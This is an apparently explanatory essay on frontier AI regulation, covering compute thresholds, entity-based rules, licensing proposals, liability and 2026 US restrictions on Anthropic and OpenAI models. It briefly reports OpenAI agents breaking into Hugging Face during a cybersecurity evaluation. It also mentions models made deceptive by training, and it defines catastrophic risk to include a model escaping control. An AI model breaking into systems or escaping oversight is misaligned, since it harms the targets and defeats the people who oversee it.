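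Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Officials can correct the threshold's mistakes case by case. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use it.

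In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and over $100 million worth of computing to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that legislators added the $100 million test after critics warned that a FLOP threshold alone would catch more and more models as computing got cheaper. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

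A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but reserved the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for their largest models. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislators later replaced this spending test with California's revenue test.

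Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the first draft of a federal law came out in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Rep. Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a later federal bill, classifies SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws. A Utah bill with the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test did not pass the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

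| Measure | Training run | Size test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (10<sup>23</sup> for biological data) | None | Notify the government, report security measures and test results | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as a presumption | None | Notify the Commission, test, reduce risks, report incidents | In force |
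| California SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Over $100 million in computing for the run | Submit a safety plan, take reasonable care | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
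| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Report on models and incidents; larger developers also face audits and outside assessment | Introduced July 2026, not passed |

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for starting from the training run. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and its error in predicting data. Models with lower error tend to have more abilities, including dangerous ones such as hacking. A more capable model will probably also have more users who rely on it, so a failure would do more harm.

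Another advantage is that a developer can estimate the size of a run before it starts, while a model can't be tested until it exists. A company that rents out chips can confirm how many its customer used without learning the customer's methods. A developer that avoids the rule by training with less computation will generally end up with a weaker model, which roughly serves the rule's purpose.

A compute threshold also spares most small companies, because large runs are expensive. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $140 million. But that price falls as chips improve, so a company that could not afford such a run in 2024 may be able to in 2028.

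### Harmless models above the line, dangerous ones below it

The definitions in these laws prevent some of the overinclusion that critics fear. The FRONTIER Act would not cover a very large model that only forecasts the weather, because it applies only to models that developers trained on broad data, designed for general output and can adapt to many different tasks. The European rule is also limited to general-purpose models. Both rules can still cover general-purpose models that happen to be harmless or that their developers have made harmless.

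In *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (2025), the research organization Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These figures count models, not companies, so 200 models could come from a few dozen developers. They are also extrapolations, but the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, by Heim and Koessler's figures. At that rate, the leading developers would go from a threshold to ten times that threshold in about 20 months.

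A regulator could raise the threshold to keep up, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, such as evidence that models of a given size are safe, or a growing number of small companies above the threshold.

The best-known argument that compute is a bad proxy for risk is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, pointed to how quickly small models overtook large ones. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) outperformed the Falcon model with 180 billion, released only a year earlier. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misdescribed the laws, which mostly use compute to decide which models to examine more closely.

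Later models strengthened Hooker's argument. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and does better the longer it works. This computation happens after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 in mathematics and coding in DeepSeek's own tests. Published figures for R1's base model imply that its main training run used roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

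Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP might perform like one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. They would still count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to its compute and other companies often do it later. By 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent. The EU counts post-training that the developer does before release, and the FRONTIER Act would count fine-tuning and other substantial changes.

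Distillation is harder to count, because a small model trained on the answers of a large one picks up many of its abilities for a fraction of the computation. The 2025 version of New York's bill addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that lawmakers wrote their rules assuming that progress comes from ever larger main training runs, and that they should look for other technical bottlenecks as companies turn to reasoning.

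These examples show that a compute threshold misses capable models, but not that the missed models were dangerous. The companies with the strongest models also kept training larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize compute thresholds but accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set in 2025. They think missed models will then be less of a problem, but the thresholds will cover too many models, and officials with little technical expertise will spread their attention over more and more companies.

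### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would base the law's coverage on the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in this one. They take no position on how strict the law's duties should be. Those duties could range from publishing test results to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear power plants do.

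One of their arguments is that training compute is hard to define. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and it is unclear whether that computation counts. It is also unclear how to count training runs that fail and restart, or a future model that might keep learning for as long as people use it. Each state could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to spend money auditing these arrangements, which would not make anyone safer.

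A law could instead name the dangerous abilities. But researchers disagree about what these are and how to measure them, and some abilities may appear in the middle of training. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to test for them, since a company that never found a dangerous ability would escape regulation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's most distinctive argument is that much of the danger comes from how a company acts and combines its models, rather than from any single model, and that the size of a training run doesn't reveal this. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or run dozens of small models as a team. It might also connect a model that acts skillfully on its own but knows no dangerous biology to a weaker model that knows some.

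They compare AI developers with banks. A lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law mostly regulates the bank rather than its individual products. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. Frontier developers change their products constantly, and it can be hard to tell when a changed model has become a new one. If the law applies to the company, nobody has to make that judgment. The company can report at regular intervals on what all its models can do, and again before any decision that might create a serious risk.

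Rules on use are no better in their account, because if training has made a model deceptive, its users are unlikely to notice and may be the ones deceived. Such rules can also cover far more people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments from AI developers, distributors and many business users. By its wording, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

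A spending threshold would exempt startups, and legislators without technical training could understand and update it. In July 2025, Anthropic suggested similar cutoffs for a transparency law, set at around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

### What size does not measure

Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest points concern what a law should examine once it applies. Inspectors who look at a whole company can learn about its security, staff and procedures, which bear directly on competence. But the $1 billion threshold for inspection doesn't measure competence or intent, so it would exempt a reckless company with a $900 million budget while covering a careful one that spends more.

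Shavell's analysis of liability suggests that a size threshold could exempt some of the wrong companies. It leaves out the small developer that would go bankrupt after any serious accident, and covers larger rivals that liability already deters to some extent. Regulating the larger companies first may still be right, because their models have more users and are usually more capable. The difference in deterrence also shrinks for disasters whose damages no company could pay.

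It also matters whether a threshold measures revenue or spending. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue escapes the heavier duties under SB 53, even if it trains the most capable model in the world. A spending test would catch it, but neither test would catch a small team that copied a leading model's methods cheaply, or one that stole a finished model and spent almost nothing.

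Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail, since courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and there are few frontier developers to watch. They worry more about developers the rules miss. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, rules for the largest companies would not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer. Restrictions on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor spending heavily on protecting infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

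They also discuss combining the two triggers, so that training a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP brings a company under a law that then covers its conduct as a whole. They call this a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are both close to this design.

### Reports, tests and halts

How much these errors matter depends on what a developer has to do after crossing the threshold. Take the ten hypothetical developers again, eight careful and two careless, with a disaster that does harm of 2,000. Suppose each has to file a report that costs it 0.1, when its run is worth 10 to it. All ten reports together cost 1. Stopping a careless run saves 30 on average, so the reports are worthwhile if they have more than a 1 in 30 chance of leading officials to stop one. The reports cost the eight careful developers 0.8 in total, whereas halting every run that crossed the threshold would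 lose the 64 that the careful developers' runs are worth to society.

The same compute threshold can trigger very different legal consequences. At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a developer in the EU has to notify officials and test its model. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop training altogether at that threshold until a federal review system existed, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Other bills would require government approval before a large run begins.

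Heim and Koessler, too, would use compute only as a first filter. A developer whose training run exceeds the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the restrictions would depend on the test results. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, as long as officials can lift any that prove unnecessary. The developer of a large but harmless model would then only have to notify the government and run some tests.

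This also answers part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers will avoid looking for dangerous abilities. If testing is compulsory for runs above a certain size, a developer can't escape the rules by not testing, though it may test badly unless someone independent runs or checks the tests.

Suppose, using invented figures, that testing costs 0.5 for each of the ten developers and that officials act on the results. They block four out of five careless developers' models and mistakenly block one in ten careful developers' models. At a harm of 2,000, society gains 57.6 from the careful developers, loses 12 from the careless ones and spends 5 on the tests. The net gain is 40.6, compared with 26.5 under the imperfect license. At a harm of 4,000, the net gain is 10.2, which is still better than a ban.

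The calculation assumes that all the danger comes from using the model after the tests. A thief could steal the model before then, or the model could do damage during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Testing after training also makes each false refusal more expensive for the developer, which has already paid for the run. The tests would still miss dangerous models below the compute threshold, because nobody is obliged to test them.

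### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Rep. Obernolte's office describes the bill's requirements as increasing with the size of the developer (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the two representatives' June draft had placed its duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue.

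The July bill has three tiers, and anyone who trains a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or starts to, is in the lowest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the others by money over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies:

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
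| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The lower revenue test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has only begun to sell its models. But a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier, because a developer has to meet both tests.

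A new Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years. The bill tells the official to aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, but allows the official only to raise the thresholds. The department could therefore exempt harmless developers as computing gets cheaper, but would have to ask Congress to lower the thresholds if small models became dangerous.

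The outside assessors judge whether a very large developer has reduced a model's risks enough that its expected benefits outweigh them, much as in the ten-developer example. If they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or a violent or similar crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

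The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Developers would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. They could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, they could go to court. Exporters of encryption in the 1990s had no comparable protection. A violation would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful one would be a crime.

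Since the order depends on a finding about a particular model, a careful developer could avoid it by showing that the model is safe. This is close to Heim and Koessler's proposal. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so on its face a modest risk that has existed for a year could qualify. These definitions also don't mention a model's benefits, although the assessors have to weigh them. A cautious Secretary could halt models that do more good than harm, and the main checks would be the time limits and the courts.

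The bill may be weaker against small, reckless developers. The emergency power applies to every developer above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but only very large developers have assessors who would notice a danger and refer it. For a company in the lowest tier, the Secretary would depend on the company's own incident reports and might learn of a problem only after something had gone wrong.

The bill has gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the Hugging Face break-in, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam called for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The original bill would also stop states from imposing their own new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, so it would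 displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The new version would let stricter state laws stand, according to a summary she released on November 19 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but she had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would reportedly also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Those requirements would depend on how a company does its research, which the size of a single training run does not reveal.

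## Proposals to license large training runs

A license would require developers to get permission before starting a large training run, which California's and Europe's compute laws do not. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable AI models, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a federal license, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* supported a similar license with several tiers. Researchers have since described what such a license might require.

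### Permission to train and permission to release

The best-known proposal appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023). Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They also included Kevin Wolf, who had run American export controls during the dispute over intrusion software, and Sara Hooker, who criticized compute thresholds a year later. Not all the authors agreed with everything in the paper.

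Anderljung and colleagues describe two licenses, one for deployment and one for development. If only deployment requires a license, a developer may train a model freely but needs permission to release it widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. If development requires a license, the developer needs permission to train the model at all. They think a deployment license may not be enough, because someone could steal a model before its release. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it and sell only what the model invents.

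Licenses to train a model and licenses to release one create different risks of false refusal. Officials deciding on a release can test the finished model, so the developer of a harmless one has evidence to offer. Before training there is no model to test, so officials have to judge the applicant. The conditions suggested for a training license are protection against theft, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run.

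Restrictions on releasing a model would depend on its test results. A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions, and one whose risks were unclear might be monitored for 12 months. A developer could release a model with both safe and dangerous uses if it added safeguards, such as checks on customers. It could not release a model whose severe risks nobody knew how to reduce. An ability would count as dangerous only if it made harm significantly more likely than without the model, so repeating information that anyone can find in a library would not count.

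The proposal is deliberately overinclusive, since it covers models that could have dangerous abilities as well as those that do. Anderljung and colleagues therefore warned that only the highest-risk activities justify a license, and only where other rules seem inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and feared that badly designed rules would slow AI safety research. They also suggested subsidies to help small developers comply.

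### Certifying a model like an aircraft

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a license in more detail and bases it mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. A new federal agency would supervise every model whose developer planned to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

| Phase | What the developer does | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
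| Ideation | Reports how much computation it plans to use | Whether the run needs certification |
| Before training | Submits the design, a timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities, and safety and security plans | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Tests unfinished versions of the model and plans the final tests | Whether to pause the run, and what the finished model must satisfy |
| Final testing | Carries out the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Whether and where the developer may deploy it |
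| After deployment | Repeats tests and reports incidents | Whether to suspend or revoke the certificate |

The agency could pause a run if the model improved much faster than forecast, for instance if it matched the best existing models a third of the way through training.

Salvador chose aviation for its safety record. By 2024, only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. That count excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the design, and Salvador notes that Boeing had concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Even an experienced agency with exact requirements can approve a dangerous product if the applicant hides the evidence.

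### A Senate bill with no pass mark

In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which is milder than their earlier framework. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers set during training) on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

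However, the bill sets no score that a model must reach, so a developer that cooperated could release its model however badly it did in the tests. It could also use the model internally, since the ban applies only to giving outsiders access. Officials could not refuse any developer that complied, whether careful or careless. A careful developer would still lose time and have to trust the government with its secrets. A very large model that only forecasts the weather would need testing too, because the bill, unlike the FRONTIER Act, does not require a covered model to be general-purpose.

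The program is meant partly to test whether a real license would work. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*.

### What each condition reveals about the applicant

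An applicant may meet a license condition because it is competent, because it means well or because it can afford to. A condition is useful if a careless or malicious developer would find it harder to meet than a careful developer with the same budget.

A developer's security against theft mostly shows how much money it has. Salvador cites research by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, which found that developers' security was inadequate and that even large investments might not stop the best-equipped states. Running a secure site takes some skill, but a company that planned to misuse its model would guard it just as closely. If good security costs every developer 5, a careful laboratory that expects to earn 4 from its run has to abandon it, while a large, careless one can pay and proceed. Salvador would let officials certify data centers in advance, so that a small developer could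 meet the condition more cheaply by renting space in one.

The forecasts of a model's abilities are a better test of competence, because the training run soon shows whether they were right. A developer that overestimates its model has to pay for unnecessary safeguards, and one that underestimates it risks a pause. But a developer can predict test scores well and still be careless with the model. An established company making a larger version of its last model would also find forecasting easier than a newcomer with an unusual method. Salvador would accept wider margins of error for novel models, which would help the newcomer but make the test less informative.

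Before release, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, with evidence for each step. The makers of submarines and railways already write these. Aviation officials can compare the evidence with exact requirements, such as that emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, and Salvador warns that very specific requirements could create an illusion of safety. He suggests that the first ones might lean toward broad principles. A good safety case would then show that somebody at the company, or a consultant it hired, understands the dangers. It would reveal little about intent, because a dishonest developer could leave out unfavorable results.

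Audits are better at detecting dishonesty, though they are more likely to expose habitual cheating than a single important lie. Salvador would have officials secretly choose some of the developer's experiments and repeat them. If the developer reports 20 results and falsifies one, officials who repeat five have a 25 percent chance of picking the falsified one. If it falsifies four, they have a 72 percent chance of picking at least one.

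An AI developer might also deceive auditors by submitting one model and deploying another. Volkswagen deceived regulators with software in 11 million cars that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road, and regulators got an explanation in 2015 only when an employee defied his supervisors. Salvador considers this kind of deception one of the hardest problems to solve and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

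Ownership checks screen for bad intent and place little burden on honest applicants. Salvador proposes that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do, partly to stop a developer from splitting a large run between providers. A licensing office could also ask who owns and finances each applicant. This might expose a hostile government behind a front company, but it would miss a respectable company willing to sell to criminals.

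A licensing agency may learn more about a developer's intent from its conduct after approval than from its application. By inspecting licensed companies, the agency can see whether they report incidents promptly and keep to deployment limits. That helps with later decisions about the same company, but a careful newcomer has no such record.

### Whether governments could enforce a license

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that malicious developers would train without a license. Governments could monitor data centers, but the cost of building a model with given abilities keeps falling, so they would have to monitor smaller and smaller ones. An early version of the Falcon language model, for example, needed only 384 chips for 60 days, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing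 would gain governments a few years at most.

Advocates reply that they want to license much larger runs. If each of Falcon's chips performed 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the run took about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a five-hundredth of Salvador's threshold. Salvador thinks secret runs above the threshold would be fairly easy to prevent, because few data centers could handle them. He was relying partly on President Biden's executive order, which required owners of the largest computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. That order has since been revoked, so a licensing law would need its own reporting rule.

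Salvador agrees that falling costs are a serious problem. DeepSeek's R1 later came close to a leading model with a main training run far below the threshold. A license could therefore control who reaches a new level of ability first, but probably not who reaches it later. A few years' delay could still help if people used it to repair vulnerable software or screen orders for dangerous DNA. Anderljung and colleagues accept that if millions of people could afford to build dangerous models, governments should put more effort into regulating how the models are used and defending against them.

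Kapoor and Narayanan also object that a license would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could expose thousands of products built on it. A license could shut out competitors and still be unenforceable if honest developers obeyed it and malicious ones did not.

Manufacturers could make a license harder to evade by building it into their chips. In one version, the regulator issues a digital permit for a certain number of operations, and the chip slows down or stops once it has used them up. The chip would enforce false refusals as strictly as correct ones, because it has no way to check whether its owner is careful. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher and teacher Jeremy Howard doubts that such controls could work without mass surveillance. He argues that they would have to cover home computers, because people can train a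 model together over the internet. If each home graphics card contributed 10<sup>13</sup> useful operations a second, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days would need about 1.2 million cards. Recruiting that many volunteers in secret would be hard, so controls on data-center chips alone might be enough for the largest runs.

### Whether the requirements would fit the danger

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues (2024) warn of "regulatory mismatch", in which a rule does not serve its supporters' purpose. A policy brief on the same research, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, points out that officials would not apply a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" consistently without clear guidance. It also warns that a new AI regulator's powers could overlap or conflict with those of existing agencies.

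Salvador wants requirements to be as measurable as possible. He suggests, for example, that a model for the general public might need a good score on a standard test of social bias. Such tests exist, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model will help cause a catastrophe. An office under pressure to show results might rely on what it can measure, and could then approve a dangerous model while refusing one that poses no threat to public safety.

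Advocates accept much of this objection. Anderljung and colleagues want governments to develop standards and tests before they impose strict rules. Salvador ranks writing the requirements and proving that a model meets them among the hardest problems. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, also conclude that drug-style approval would suit AI poorly if governments applied it simplistically.

Stanford HAI recommends outside audits with government oversight and reports of harmful incidents, so that officials can learn about the risks without a large new agency. Lawmakers have since moved in this direction with the state laws on incident reports and the audits in the FRONTIER Act. These measures rarely stop a careful developer, but incident reports may come too late for the disasters that a license is supposed to prevent.

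Licensing also gives companies a reason to influence the regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan regarded the industry's lobbying for a license as regulatory capture, in which companies get a regulator to serve their interests. To guard against capture, Anderljung and colleagues suggest hiring independent experts and making officials wait before taking industry jobs. Since 2023, American lawmakers have put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, which would be surprising if those companies had written the rules to keep out small competitors. But those laws require reports, not licenses, so they are limited evidence about who would benefit from a licensing law.

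### Who would control the most powerful models

Howard objects to licensing mainly because he thinks it would concentrate power. He wrote his essay in response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, on which he had given feedback. He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer because nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. A government that insists on safety will therefore let the public use only a restricted service, while people inside a few companies keep access to the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, these insiders will have an enormous advantage. People who want power will try to steal the model, or seek jobs at the companies or on the licensing board. Howard would rather have developers publish powerful models so that many people can use them to find and counter threats.

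Anderljung and colleagues list concentration of power and government abuse among the risks of their own proposal. They want officials to be able to stop dominant companies from abusing their position, and they want governments to support wide access to low-risk systems. Publishing a model gives criminals the full version too, so Howard's approach depends on whether defenders gain more from it than attackers, which Anderljung and colleagues leave as an open question.

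Events since 2023 have not settled the dispute. DeepSeek published R1, so it is not only a few companies that have strong models. But the cost of the largest runs already limits who can attempt them, and a license would require officials' approval as well. Governments can also influence releases without a licensing law, as American officials were informally vetting some models by mid-2026.

The US Constitution might limit a licensing board's power. American courts seldom allow prior restraints, which are government restrictions on speech before it takes place. A license to publish a model's weights resembles the license Daniel Bernstein needed for his encryption program. The withdrawn 1999 opinion rejected that requirement partly because officials had unlimited discretion. A license to train seems easier to defend, since a training run communicates nothing to anyone until the developer releases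 the result. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give models' algorithms or outputs some protection without ruling out regulation. The government would also have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Deadlines, written reasons and quick access to a court would make a license easier to defend and help careful applicants overturn mistaken refusals.

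### Regulating use instead

Howard would regulate risky uses of models rather than training. A company that connected a model to a hospital or a power grid would have to disclose this, and might need a safety check first. Governments would also secure the equipment that an attacker needs, such as machines that print DNA. Anderljung and colleagues support such protections alongside a license.

These rules would not deny any developer permission to train. A check on DNA orders would also work against people using stolen models, foreign models or models below the compute threshold, all of which a license could miss. But a check works only if an attacker has to pass through it, and someone planning a cyberattack may need only a model and an internet connection.

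Howard goes further and claims that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Testing a model is a kind of use, but a rule on using models in hospitals and power grids would not have covered it. Use-based rules would therefore have to cover what developers do with their own models, which would require officials to look inside the companies.

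### Punitive damages for near misses

Howard would hold the person who misuses a model liable, and the toolmaker would usually pay nothing. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that developers themselves should pay. He wanted to solve a problem in Shavell's theory, where a company takes too little care if a disaster would cost more than it owns. Under Weil's proposal, a court could add punitive damages when a model caused a smaller accident that might have been a disaster, even if the developer had not acted maliciously. The developer would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one bankrupted it.

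In the ten-developer example, suppose each developer owns 100 and a disaster would cause harm of 2,000, so victims could never recover 1,900 of it. Suppose smaller accidents cause harm of 5 and happen 20 times as often, and no run has more than one accident. If the court adds a twentieth of the unrecoverable 1,900, or 95, to the damages for each smaller accident, the developer pays 100 after either kind of accident.

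A careful developer with a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster and a 2 percent chance of a smaller accident expects to pay 2.1 in damages, so it goes ahead with a training run that earns it 10. A careless developer, with chances of 2 percent and 40 percent, expects to pay 42 and cancels the run. Without punitive damages, it would expect to pay only 4 and would go ahead. Punitive damages therefore deter the careless developer without stopping the careful one, and no official has to decide in advance which developers are careful.

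Weil's proposal depends on smaller accidents happening before a disaster and on victims being able to trace them to the developer. If the disaster comes first, the company goes bankrupt and most victims get nothing. The proposal also fails to deter a sincere but incompetent developer who believes his risk is low, because he expects to pay only 2.1 and trains the model anyway. Courts would have to estimate how likely a disaster had been, and experts disagree about such estimates. The punitive damages in the example are 19 times the harm done, but the US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. Unless courts accepted an exception for near misses, they might award too little to deter the careless developer.

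## The US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in mid-2026

Congress has not passed a licensing law for AI, but in the spring and summer of 2026 the Trump administration decided case by case who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models. It asked Anthropic not to share one model more widely, used export controls that took two other Anthropic models off the market, and asked OpenAI to hold back its newest model. These measures applied to the release and use of finished models, and neither company had to stop training new ones. Even so, they are the closest the United States has come to licensing frontier models in practice, and they restricted many people who wanted to use the models to protect computers.

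### The Mythos request and the executive order

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic then planned to add about 70 more organizations. On April 29 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the expansion, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

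Officials reportedly feared that the model's abilities would get into the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so. In theory Anthropic could have ignored the request, but it was already in a dispute with the government, which had put it on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

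The request lasted about five weeks. On June 2, after talks with the government and others, Anthropic admitted about 150 new organizations, twice as many as it first planned.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day, after postponing a broader version in May. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models are covered based on classified tests of their cyber abilities, rather than on how much computation went into them.

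The order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. But the order also leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The order of June 12

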